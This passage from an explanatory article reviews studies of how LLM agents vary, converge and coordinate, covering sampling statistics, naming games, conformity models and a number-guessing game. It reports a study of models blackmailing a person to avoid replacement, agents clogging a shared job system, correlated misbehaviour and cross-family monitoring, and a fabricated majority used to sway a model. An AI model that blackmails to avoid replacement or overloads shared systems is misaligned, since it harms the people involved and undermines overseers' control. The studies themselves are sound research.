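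The same data also show a good deal of agreement between attempts. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, five separate attempts would all have succeeded on about 0.5 per cent of tasks. The actual figure was 15.5 per cent, presumably because some tasks were easy enough to solve with almost any approach the agent took.

### One transcript or a thousand

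A single transcript is one draw from all the texts the model could have written, and it can mislead readers about the model's reasons as well as its results. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person who is about to replace them. In some runs, the written reasoning mentioned the model's own survival, and a reader of one such transcript would naturally take survival to be the motive. The researchers kept the text before a given sentence, had the model write the rest again 100 times, and counted how often it still chose blackmail. They also repeated the process until the idea in the sentence no longer reappeared later in the text. Removing the sentences about survival made almost no difference to the outcome, and less than removing sentences that laid out a plan.

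Repeated runs also let researchers separate consistent errors from scattered ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which its runs share, and variance, which changes from run to run, so a model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They generally took at least 30 samples per question from several 2025 models, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among runs on the same task, although a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

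Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with something more like an industrial accident. But a model may give the same wrong answer every time because it misreads the question, and the Django runs had very different results despite sharing a goal. Consistent behaviour is at least a reason to look for a goal, but scattered behaviour isn't evidence against one.

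The number of runs matters too. If a model does something half the time, ten runs could easily show it three times or seven, while the rate in 1,000 runs will usually be within three percentage points of the true one. If 1,000 runs never show it, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or about 300 agents in a deployment of 100,000. The runs also have to be random draws, because with the fix in place and the temperature at zero, a thousand completions would be identical and give no more information than one.

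Suppose a model begins a repair by opening the test file in 60 per cent of runs and the source file in the other 40 per cent. Two runs of the same prompt will then start differently 48 per cent of the time, so seeing two agents open different files tells us almost nothing about whether their goals differ. If the model were given different instructions and opened the test file first in only 5 per cent of many runs, the instructions would clearly have changed its behaviour, and it would make sense to ask whether they had also changed its goal.

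## Agents that made the same choice without agreeing on it

Agreement between agents is as easy to misread as disagreement. In experiments that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups of agents had to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use a shared forum and code repository. In an early version of the experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a named line of work that programmers keep apart from the main code until it is ready. "MVP" is short for "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, and a game loop is the cycle that reads the player's input and updates the world. Dozens of other names would also have made sense.

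Anthropic also ran a writers' workshop in which agents wrote short fiction and criticised each other's work. The instructions gave no subject, yet several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in the same run might have seen each other's titles, but when the title recurs in another run with new agents, it more likely comes from the model.

Agents can cause harm by all making the same choice. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often would help an agent whose rivals asked rarely, but the system clogged when they all did it. The agents may also have reacted to each other, since an agent whose job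 is refused has a reason to ask more often. Neither explanation requires any agent to have wanted the system to fail.

### Why random draws can keep landing on one answer

Random sampling spreads choices only as widely as the model's probabilities do. Suppose that 20 branch names, each a single token, have equal scores, so each has a probability of 5 per cent. If training raises one name's score by 3.35 points, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 60 per cent. The draws are still random, but most of them now give the same name. A temperature of 2 would reduce that name's probability to 22 per cent, but it would also make the agent's code more random.

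Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection and then "post-train" it to give useful answers. In post-training, the model usually learns from example answers and then from comparisons in which a person or a program rates one answer above another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that one-word answers from 105 models converge. It cites evidence that post-training concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, which in a one-word answer is the entire reply.

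Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety most. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training on examples preserved variety and training on comparisons reduced it. After training on comparisons, a model's answers to the same question all meant much the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test. But *The One-Word Census* cites a study that found answers had already converged after training on examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model family with public training data, on 15 tasks and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data.

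*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse back to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The cartographer may have a similar origin, but outsiders can't check because Claude's training data isn't public.

### How many matches to expect

Whether 18 matches out of 30 need explaining depends on what agents would do alone. If a lone agent picks "mvp-game-loop" with probability 0.6, the expected number among 30 separate agents is 30 × 0.6 = 18, which is what Anthropic saw, and anything from 13 to 23 would be unremarkable. If an investigator instead assumes that agents choose among 1,000 equally likely names, the expected number choosing any particular name is 0.03. The chance that 18 or more agree on the same name is then about 1 in 10⁴³, so the same result would look like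 coordination.

The probability of 0.6 has to come from isolated runs, not from the group itself. An investigator who gets it by dividing 18 by 30 will always find that the expected count is 18. If isolated agents chose the name only 20 per cent of the time, the expected count would be 6, and about two groups in a million would have 18 or more agents choosing it. The investigator would then have good reason to look for contact between the agents.

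A more general measure covers all the names at once. The pairwise match rate, M, is the probability that two separate runs give the same answer. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, then:

M = Σᵢ pᵢ²

This calculation gave 0.51 for the dog example. Thirty agents form 435 pairs. With 1,000 equally likely names, M is 0.001, so the agents would produce about 0.44 matching pairs on average. If one name has a probability of 0.6 and all the others are rare, M is about 0.36, and the average rises to about 157 matching pairs. Eighteen agents with the same name make 153 matching pairs, which is close to that average.

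To estimate M, an investigator runs the prompt n times in isolation and counts the number of runs, mᵣ, that give each answer r:

M ≈ Σᵣ mᵣ(mᵣ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The formula divides the matching pairs by all pairs, and subtracting one avoids counting a run as a match with itself. If 50 runs give one name 30 times, another 10 times, and ten others once each, the estimate is (30 × 29 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), or 0.39. Even with 50 runs, the true probability of the leading name could easily be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74, which corresponds to 14 to 22 agents in a group of 30.

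The isolated agents need the same instructions and tools as the group, including a forum, but an empty one.

Anthropic doesn't report a baseline of this kind. Its agents could communicate, and communication alone can lead a group to agree on an arbitrary name, so it is plausible that they chose independently, but nobody has shown it. They started together, so they had little to read before choosing. An agent that had seen the name in the repository would also have had a reason to avoid it, because agents putting different work on one branch interfere with each other's work. But the game's usual instructions included forming teams, and some agents may have copied a name to join one. The logs could help identify independent choices, because an agent that created its branch before opening any post or list containing the name can't have copied it.

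### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity in longer texts. The researchers sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Long answers rarely match word for word, so they used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how close the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

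A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but note that this is not a matched comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the same data by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

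Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things, with 50 separate runs per model and question. They took several precautions to stop people using AI, such as disabling copy and paste. Two people picked at random gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for two runs of one model and 37 per cent for two different models. These figures make a high match rate between agents without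 contact unsurprising, though they don't carry over directly to Anthropic's agents, because a branch name leaves more room for variety than a colour does.

### Making the same mistake

Accurate models agree partly because they are right. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly must agree on at least 80 per cent of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) excludes this source of agreement by considering only questions that both models got wrong. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would have produced 33 per cent agreement. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

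Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Random picking is an easy baseline to beat, though, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone, and people might well share many of these mistakes.

Shared mistakes limit how accurate a group's vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right.

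Matching choices can also affect people outside the group. Kim and colleagues simulated job markets in which each employer picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none, although the employers had not agreed to exclude anyone.

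Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour could be correlated in the same way. Something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, could cause many agents to misbehave at once without any messages between them. He recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally one from another family. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would help less when both models are highly capable.

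### Matching on purpose

People can also match deliberately without any contact. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed a game in which two people who can't communicate win a prize only if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Neither word is better, but most people say "heads" because they expect the other person to. Schelling called such an option a focal point. For strangers trying to meet in Paris, the focal point might be the Eiffel Tower.

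Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They promised some participants a reward only for giving the same answer as a partner, and others only for giving a different one. They divided 301 people among the three sets of instructions. The people could win a dollar, while the models were only given a description of a reward. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Instruction | Two people | Two runs of one model | Two different models |
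|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models matched copies of themselves more often when told to try. The prompts for matching and differing were the same except for the reward rule, so the gap between 72 and 27 per cent is due to that rule. The free-choice prompt is harder to compare with these two because it didn't tell the models to think thoroughly.

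The models also changed their answers when they had to match. They chose the number 1 in 78.8 per cent of responses, up from 5.8 per cent when any positive number would do. They had moved from their usual numbers to one that another model was likely to pick.

Some models did not follow the average pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 matched itself 89 per cent of the time without being asked to, but only 79 per cent of the time when asked. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched itself 92, 92 and 93 per cent of the time under the three instructions, so its match rate could not be used to tell which instruction it had been given. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and fell by 2.0 when they had to differ, and neither change was statistically significant.

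Differing should be easier than matching. An agent that picks uniformly at random from 100 options will differ from any partner 99 per cent of the time. The models could produce enough different answers to do much better than they did. When asked to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, two runs of one model matched only 12 per cent of the time. Agents can therefore keep making the same choice even when they have a reason not to, as the agents in the job queue did.

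Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, got weaker results on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models agreed more than people when simply picking an answer, but their advantage shrank when they had to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option, which is useless when the partner may see the options in another order. The results may differ from Ballestero and colleagues' partly because these groups mixed several models, since Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated much better.

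An instruction can change an agent's written reasoning more than it changes the agent's choices. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning. Under the instruction to match, the share that discussed what the partner might choose, or which answer stood out as unique, was 68 percentage points higher, while agreement was only 14 points higher.

Agents that match by accident are each choosing what they would have chosen anyway, so they should keep matching whether or not they are rewarded for it. An agent that is trying to match will give up its usual answer if it expects its partner to choose another. Anthropic could test which of these produced "mvp-game-loop" by running isolated agents on the same game, telling some that they will be rewarded for choosing the same branch name as the others and some that they will be rewarded for choosing a different one. If how often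 they chose the name depended on the reward, that would show they can use it as a focal point. The original 18 might still have chosen it out of habit, because nobody had offered them a reward for matching. Even agents that match on purpose may each want only their own reward, and when each makes a single choice in isolation, they cannot help each other.

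## Populations that agree on an arbitrary option

Isolated agents match only at the rate set by their separate probabilities. If agents can see each other's choices and choose again, a group can become unanimous, even when no option is better than another and no agent is trying to match. Blind copying is the simplest rule that has this effect.

### Copying a random member

Suppose that six of ten agents support option A and four support option B. At each step, one agent chosen at random adopts the option of a random member of the group, possibly itself. A gains a supporter when a supporter of B copies a supporter of A, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A loses one when a supporter of A copies a supporter of B, also with probability 0.24. The expected number of A's supporters after the step is therefore still six. Gains and losses balance in the same way at every other split,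 so the number of A's supporters is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

The actual number still rises and falls, and it stops changing only at ten or zero, when there is nobody left to copy the other option from. From any other split, some sequence of copies leads to unanimity, so the group is certain to agree eventually. The expected number of A's supporters starts at six and is still six at the end, when the actual number is either ten or zero. If p is the probability that A wins, then 10p = 6, so p = 0.6. Reaching agreement takes about 63 steps on average, or roughly six per agent.

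Agents that copy each other at random eventually all agree, so unanimity is no evidence that anyone wanted to agree. Under this null model, an option's chance of winning equals its starting share of supporters. If many groups of ten start with six supporters of A and A wins in 90 per cent of them, the agents are doing more than copying at random. They may prefer A, or they may favour whichever option is ahead. To tell which, an investigator can start other groups with only four supporters of A. A preference for A would make it win more than 40 per cent of the time, while a pull toward the majority would make it win less.

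Physicists call neutral copying the voter model. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) mentions it as a way to model consensus among language-model agents, but in experiments these agents usually deviate from the model.

### A game of matching letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a "naming game". A program repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group, usually of 24, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.

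The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentioned a population. An agent that had met five partners therefore had no way to know that they were different players. The agent's stated objective was to maximise its own points, given how the other player behaved.

Groups built on each of the four models settled on a single letter. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 70B took longer. With Llama 3, agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters, and groups of 200 took about as many rounds as small ones, though larger groups have more interactions per round.

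The agents reached agreement even though, as Ashery and colleagues report, they often tried to hold down their partner's score and sometimes accepted a loss to do it. They agreed because of how they responded to their own results. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its first partner used the same letter again 99.4 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, it switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Two mismatched agents therefore usually exchanged letters, which left the number of agents using each letter unchanged, as neutral copying does on average. The balance began to shift only when agents had two interactions to remember.

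### How an unbiased start leads to a biased result

If every letter were equally attractive, groups should settle on each one equally often. When the choices included A, most agents picked it immediately and the groups settled on it, so the model's preference was a common cause of the agreement. When the choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with having no preference, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

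The preference appeared at the third choice. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. Agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, these two figures would be equal. Across all histories, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time on their third choice. Agents then met M more often and scored more matches with it, which made them more likely to use it again.

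Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack. The members show no bias in their first choices, but an individual model does favor one option after certain histories of interaction. A researcher could find this preference in a single agent by supplying those histories, but a test that starts with an empty memory will miss it.

### Committed minorities

Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added a minority of agents that always used the other. The table shows how often each letter won in the original groups, and how large a committed minority had to be to make a group switch from that letter.

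| Model | Groups settling on M and on Q | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

An agent that keeps meeting committed users of Q loses points until mismatches fill its short memory, and then it switches. It then says Q to ordinary partners too, which puts the same pressure on them. In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on Q was so unstable that the agents returned to M even without committed agents. With Llama 3, a single committed agent could be enough to make 47 agents switch letters, which an observer might mistake for a joint decision.

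These thresholds are rough, because they come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups favoured M is also weak, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold for overturning a convention was about 25 per cent.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

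Asking a language model for every choice takes many queries in large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, reduced the number needed for the game with two words. Each past interaction has four possible records, so a memory of up to five interactions can take 1,365 forms. The researchers gave a model each of these memories and stored the probabilities it assigned to the two words. A simulated agent then looked up its current memory in this table and drew a word at random using the stored probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups that queried the model each time.

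Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, created new ones and reversed a few. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

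Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60 per cent of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Under neutral copying, size would make no difference: a group with 600 supporters of A out of 1,000 also ends unanimous for A with probability 0.6. A slight tilt changes this. Suppose that A gains 20 supporters for every 19 it loses, and that the group starts evenly split. The probability that A wins is then

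1 / (1 + (19/20)^(N/2))

where N is the number of agents. This gives 0.56 for ten agents, 0.93 for 100 and nearly 1 for 1,000. In a small group, a short run of luck can bring about unanimity for B before the tilt has much effect. A large group would need a far longer run of luck.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the random draws with an equation, a method physicists call mean-field theory. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose current memory is k:

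dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k and the double sum counts those arriving. Chance averages out in an infinite population, so the starting point fully determines how the population changes.

Unanimous agreement on either word is a fixed point of this equation, but it may be unstable, meaning that a few deviations grow instead of dying out. For most models and word pairs, agreement was stable either on both words or only on the favoured one. If both are stable, the starting point determines which word the group settles on. All agents begin with empty memories, so large groups start from the same point and settle on the same word.

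In large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", unanimous agreement on either word was unstable, and the agents kept using both. They would have earned more points by agreeing, so a reward for matching one partner at a time does not guarantee agreement across a group. Agreement also does not require any regard for the group, since each simulated agent consists of a memory and 1,365 stored probabilities, none of which refers to a population.

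### Following the majority without a reward

Agents can converge even without points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title), gave ten Claude, GPT and Llama models a choice between the letters k and z. Each group of agents started evenly split. At every step, a program picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt described the others as "friends" but contained no reward or request to agree. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice.

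The letters had to be meaningless because models strongly favoured "yes" over "no". Models still showed a slight preference between k and z, which the researchers cancelled by swapping the two letters at random. The researchers then ran groups of 50 for about ten choices per agent. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo groups became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did.

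Write m for the first option's lead, which is its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. A split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = (1 + tanh(βm)) / 2

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either option.

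A choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and m is the group's current average. Under neutral copying, an updating agent's expected choice is m, so the lead doesn't change on average. Under the new formula, the expected choice is tanh(βm). With m = 0.2 and β = 1.5, this is 0.29, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.8 it is only 0.16, so the lead tends to fade, and the threshold between the two cases is β = 1.

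De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model the team tested follows the same law. The preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went against small majorities to some extent.

### Chance and the limits on group size

When a group is evenly split, there is no majority to follow. A few chance choices create a small lead, and if β is above 1, the lead tends to grow. Chance therefore determines which letter wins, even in groups that always reach agreement.

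Reaching unanimity also depends on chance. With β = 1.5, the lead stops growing at 0.86, when about 93 per cent of agents support the same option. Even an agent facing a unanimous group would choose the other option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2β)), or about 5 per cent. A group of ten will still often be unanimous for a moment, but in a group of 1,000, dozens of agents would be dissenting at any time, and unanimity would almost never occur.

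A rough limit on group size is the point at which a nearly unanimous group has about one dissenter on average. Setting N × e^(−2β) equal to 1 gives β = (ln N) / 2, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from a fuller calculation. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. The time to reach unanimity grows slowly with group size above the threshold but exponentially below it, where a large group will in practice never reach unanimity.

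For most of the models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in informal human groups, but they didn't give people the same task. The timing result for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

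Random token draws may account for little of this randomness. For a choice between two tokens, the law has the same form as the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, where 2βm equals the difference in scores divided by the temperature. If the draws were the only source of randomness, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut β to a fifth of its value. Tests on three models showed no substantial change. The prompts are a more likely source, because each one gave the agents random names and might also swap the letters. Even at a temperature of zero, a model can respond differently to two lists that have the same totals but look different.

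### Newer models and options with meaning

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and members of the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. None of these was its developer's most capable model, and the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The results may not apply to agents that reason at length before acting.

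This time the options had meanings. The researchers wrote 100 pairs, most of them political, and a few such as "cats" and "dogs". They added a bias term, h, to the formula:

P(m) = (1 + tanh(β(m + h))) / 2

A positive h means the model prefers the first option, and the second needs a lead of h to cancel that preference. The formula fitted almost all combinations of models and opinions. In three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force held steady or rose as groups grew, while the bias tended to shrink. The weakening seen in the older models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

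A group can get stuck on the option that its members like less. With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses its preferred option 69 per cent of the time. If the other option already leads by 0.9, the agent chooses its preferred option only 6 per cent of the time, and the group stays about 94 per cent in favour of the less preferred one. For β = 2, such a majority can last only if the bias is below about 0.27.

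In groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split, "gender self-identification" always won over "biological sex classification". When "biological sex classification" started with a lead of 0.8, it won in nearly every run. But "renewable energy" beat "fossil fuels" from every starting point, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always moved toward "gender self-identification". The researchers estimate that Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, Gemini groups on about 60 per cent and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30 per cent.

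The researchers also added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the gender pair, the ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, a stubborn group less than a tenth as large as the ordinary one was enough to make it change sides. The ordinary agents did not remember the stubborn ones, but the list of current opinions still reflected the stubborn agents' influence.

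### What agreement leaves open

Neither design gave agents the goal of group consensus. Agents in the naming game had a reason to match their partners but did not know that a group existed, while agents in the majority experiments saw the whole group but had no stated reason to match anyone. In both designs, agreement arose because agents' choices influenced one another, and the model's own preferences often affected which option won.

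Large groups are more predictable in the naming game, but De Marzo and colleagues' earlier work found that they often fail to agree. Part of the difference comes from how the studies define agreement. Flint and colleagues count a group as agreeing once 98 per cent of its recent interactions are matches, while the majority experiments require every agent to agree. Suppose the majority force, β, is 2.5 in a group of 1,000. About seven agents would dissent at any time, and two agents picked at random would match 98.6 per cent of the time. That would meet the first standard, but the second would limit a group with this β to about 150 members. The published size limits therefore apply only to unanimity, and groups far above them can still agree almost completely.

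De Marzo and colleagues conclude from their newer experiments that aligning each agent with human values does not guarantee that a group of them will be aligned. They call a group misaligned if it supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, such as a group that would choose coffee but gets stuck on tea. AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* goes further and refers to groups "collectively making the wrong decisions", although many of the pairs of options have no right answer. Flint and colleagues also use the word "misalignment", but say that their measure does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

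The experiments do support the narrower warning that a model's answer to an evenly divided group can poorly predict its answer when nearly everyone disagrees with it, so developers should test both. De Marzo and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could invent a majority to make a model take a position it would otherwise reject. That is plausible, but their agents only named an opinion, with no evidence to weigh and no action to take. A model might resist the majority more if it had to do something harmful.

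It is also unclear how much of this is a response to other agents. A model shown a list in which "k" appears 40 times and "z" 9 times might write "k" simply because it tends to continue repeated text. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt, but every version presented the list as other people's or agents' choices. They could test for simple repetition by presenting the same list as stock codes in a warehouse. If the model followed the majority just as strongly, there would be little reason to call its behaviour conformity.

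De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results "show a basic ingredient is in place", but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. ScienceAlert illustrates a practical risk with a shared codebase in which agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common. Even if each agent has good reason to follow the existing code, the group could keep the worse function for years.

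Agents would show a goal of group consensus if they gave something up for it. Suppose an agent in a naming game learns that nearly everyone uses M but its next partner always says Q. The agent would earn 100 points by saying Q, whereas it would lose 50 by saying M to match the rest of the group. An agent that wants only points will say Q. None of these experiments offered such a choice.

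## Ten agents guessing a hidden number

The agents in the naming game and the majority experiments became more alike as they interacted. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University studied a game that a group usually loses if its members are all alike. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After a failed round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. No agent sees another's guess or knows how many others there are.

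Riedl took the game from Robert Goldstone and colleagues, who found that groups of people reliably solve it by falling into different roles. The game shows how hard coordination is to measure and how much of it is possible with almost no communication, since the agents are linked only by the feedback on their total.

### Why identical agents get stuck

If ten agents all name the same number, their sum is a multiple of ten. The project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives the example of a target of 55, which falls between ten fives (50) and ten sixes (60). Suppose all ten agents search by halving, each time naming the middle of the range that is still possible. They name 25, 12, 6, 3, 4 and then 5. Each agent has now seen that 5 was too low and 6 was too high, and no whole number lies between them. If they keep following the feedback, they will switch between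 5 and 6 together forever.

Each agent has searched sensibly, but its record looks contradictory because the nine other agents changed their guesses whenever it did. Riedl simulated groups that always search this way, and they generally won only when the target was divisible by the group's size.

### How random draws help

To reach 55, five agents could say 5 and the other five could say 6. They have no way to agree on who says which number, but random sampling can split them. If each agent independently picks 5 or 6 with equal probability, exactly five will pick 6 in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about one round in four. The group would soon win even if no agent adjusted to the others.

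The agents are less likely to hit other targets by luck. For a target of 51, exactly one agent must say 6, which happens in about one round in a hundred at the same probabilities. A lucky hit is also less likely if the agents react strongly to the feedback. If each one says 6 with probability 0.9 after hearing "too low", an even split comes up about once in 670 rounds.

A random difference can also last. Suppose one agent says 5, another says 6, and both hear "too low". Their records now differ, so they may respond differently in the next round even though they have the same weights and instructions. One might keep guessing slightly higher than the other for the rest of the game. Physicists call it symmetry breaking when a chance event separates parts that were interchangeable.

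Riedl measured the effect of temperature in 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running 50 games for each combination of group size (3 to 15 agents) and temperature (eleven values from 0 to 1). Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) by about 1.50. A group with a 50 per cent chance of winning at 0 would therefore have about a 60 per cent chance at 1. This fits the idea that noise breaks the symmetry, but it doesn't show whether the noise produced lucky totals or led agents to take on lasting roles.

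Each additional agent multiplied the odds of winning by 0.92, so going from 3 agents to 15 would lower a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 27 per cent. This may be partly arithmetic, since three identical agents can reach every third target and fifteen can reach only every fifteenth.

### Information that agents carry together

Because luck can win the game, a win is weak evidence of coordination. Riedl looked for it instead in the sequence of guesses, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

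I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of a value of X and a value of Y. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The total is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose two agents each toss a coin and write down 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if the numbers differ, a rule logicians call "exclusive or". Someone who sees only one number still has a 50 per cent chance of guessing whether the lamp is on, so each number alone carries zero bits of information about the lamp. The two numbers together settle whether it is on, so they carry one bit. That bit is synergy, because it is available only from both numbers jointly.

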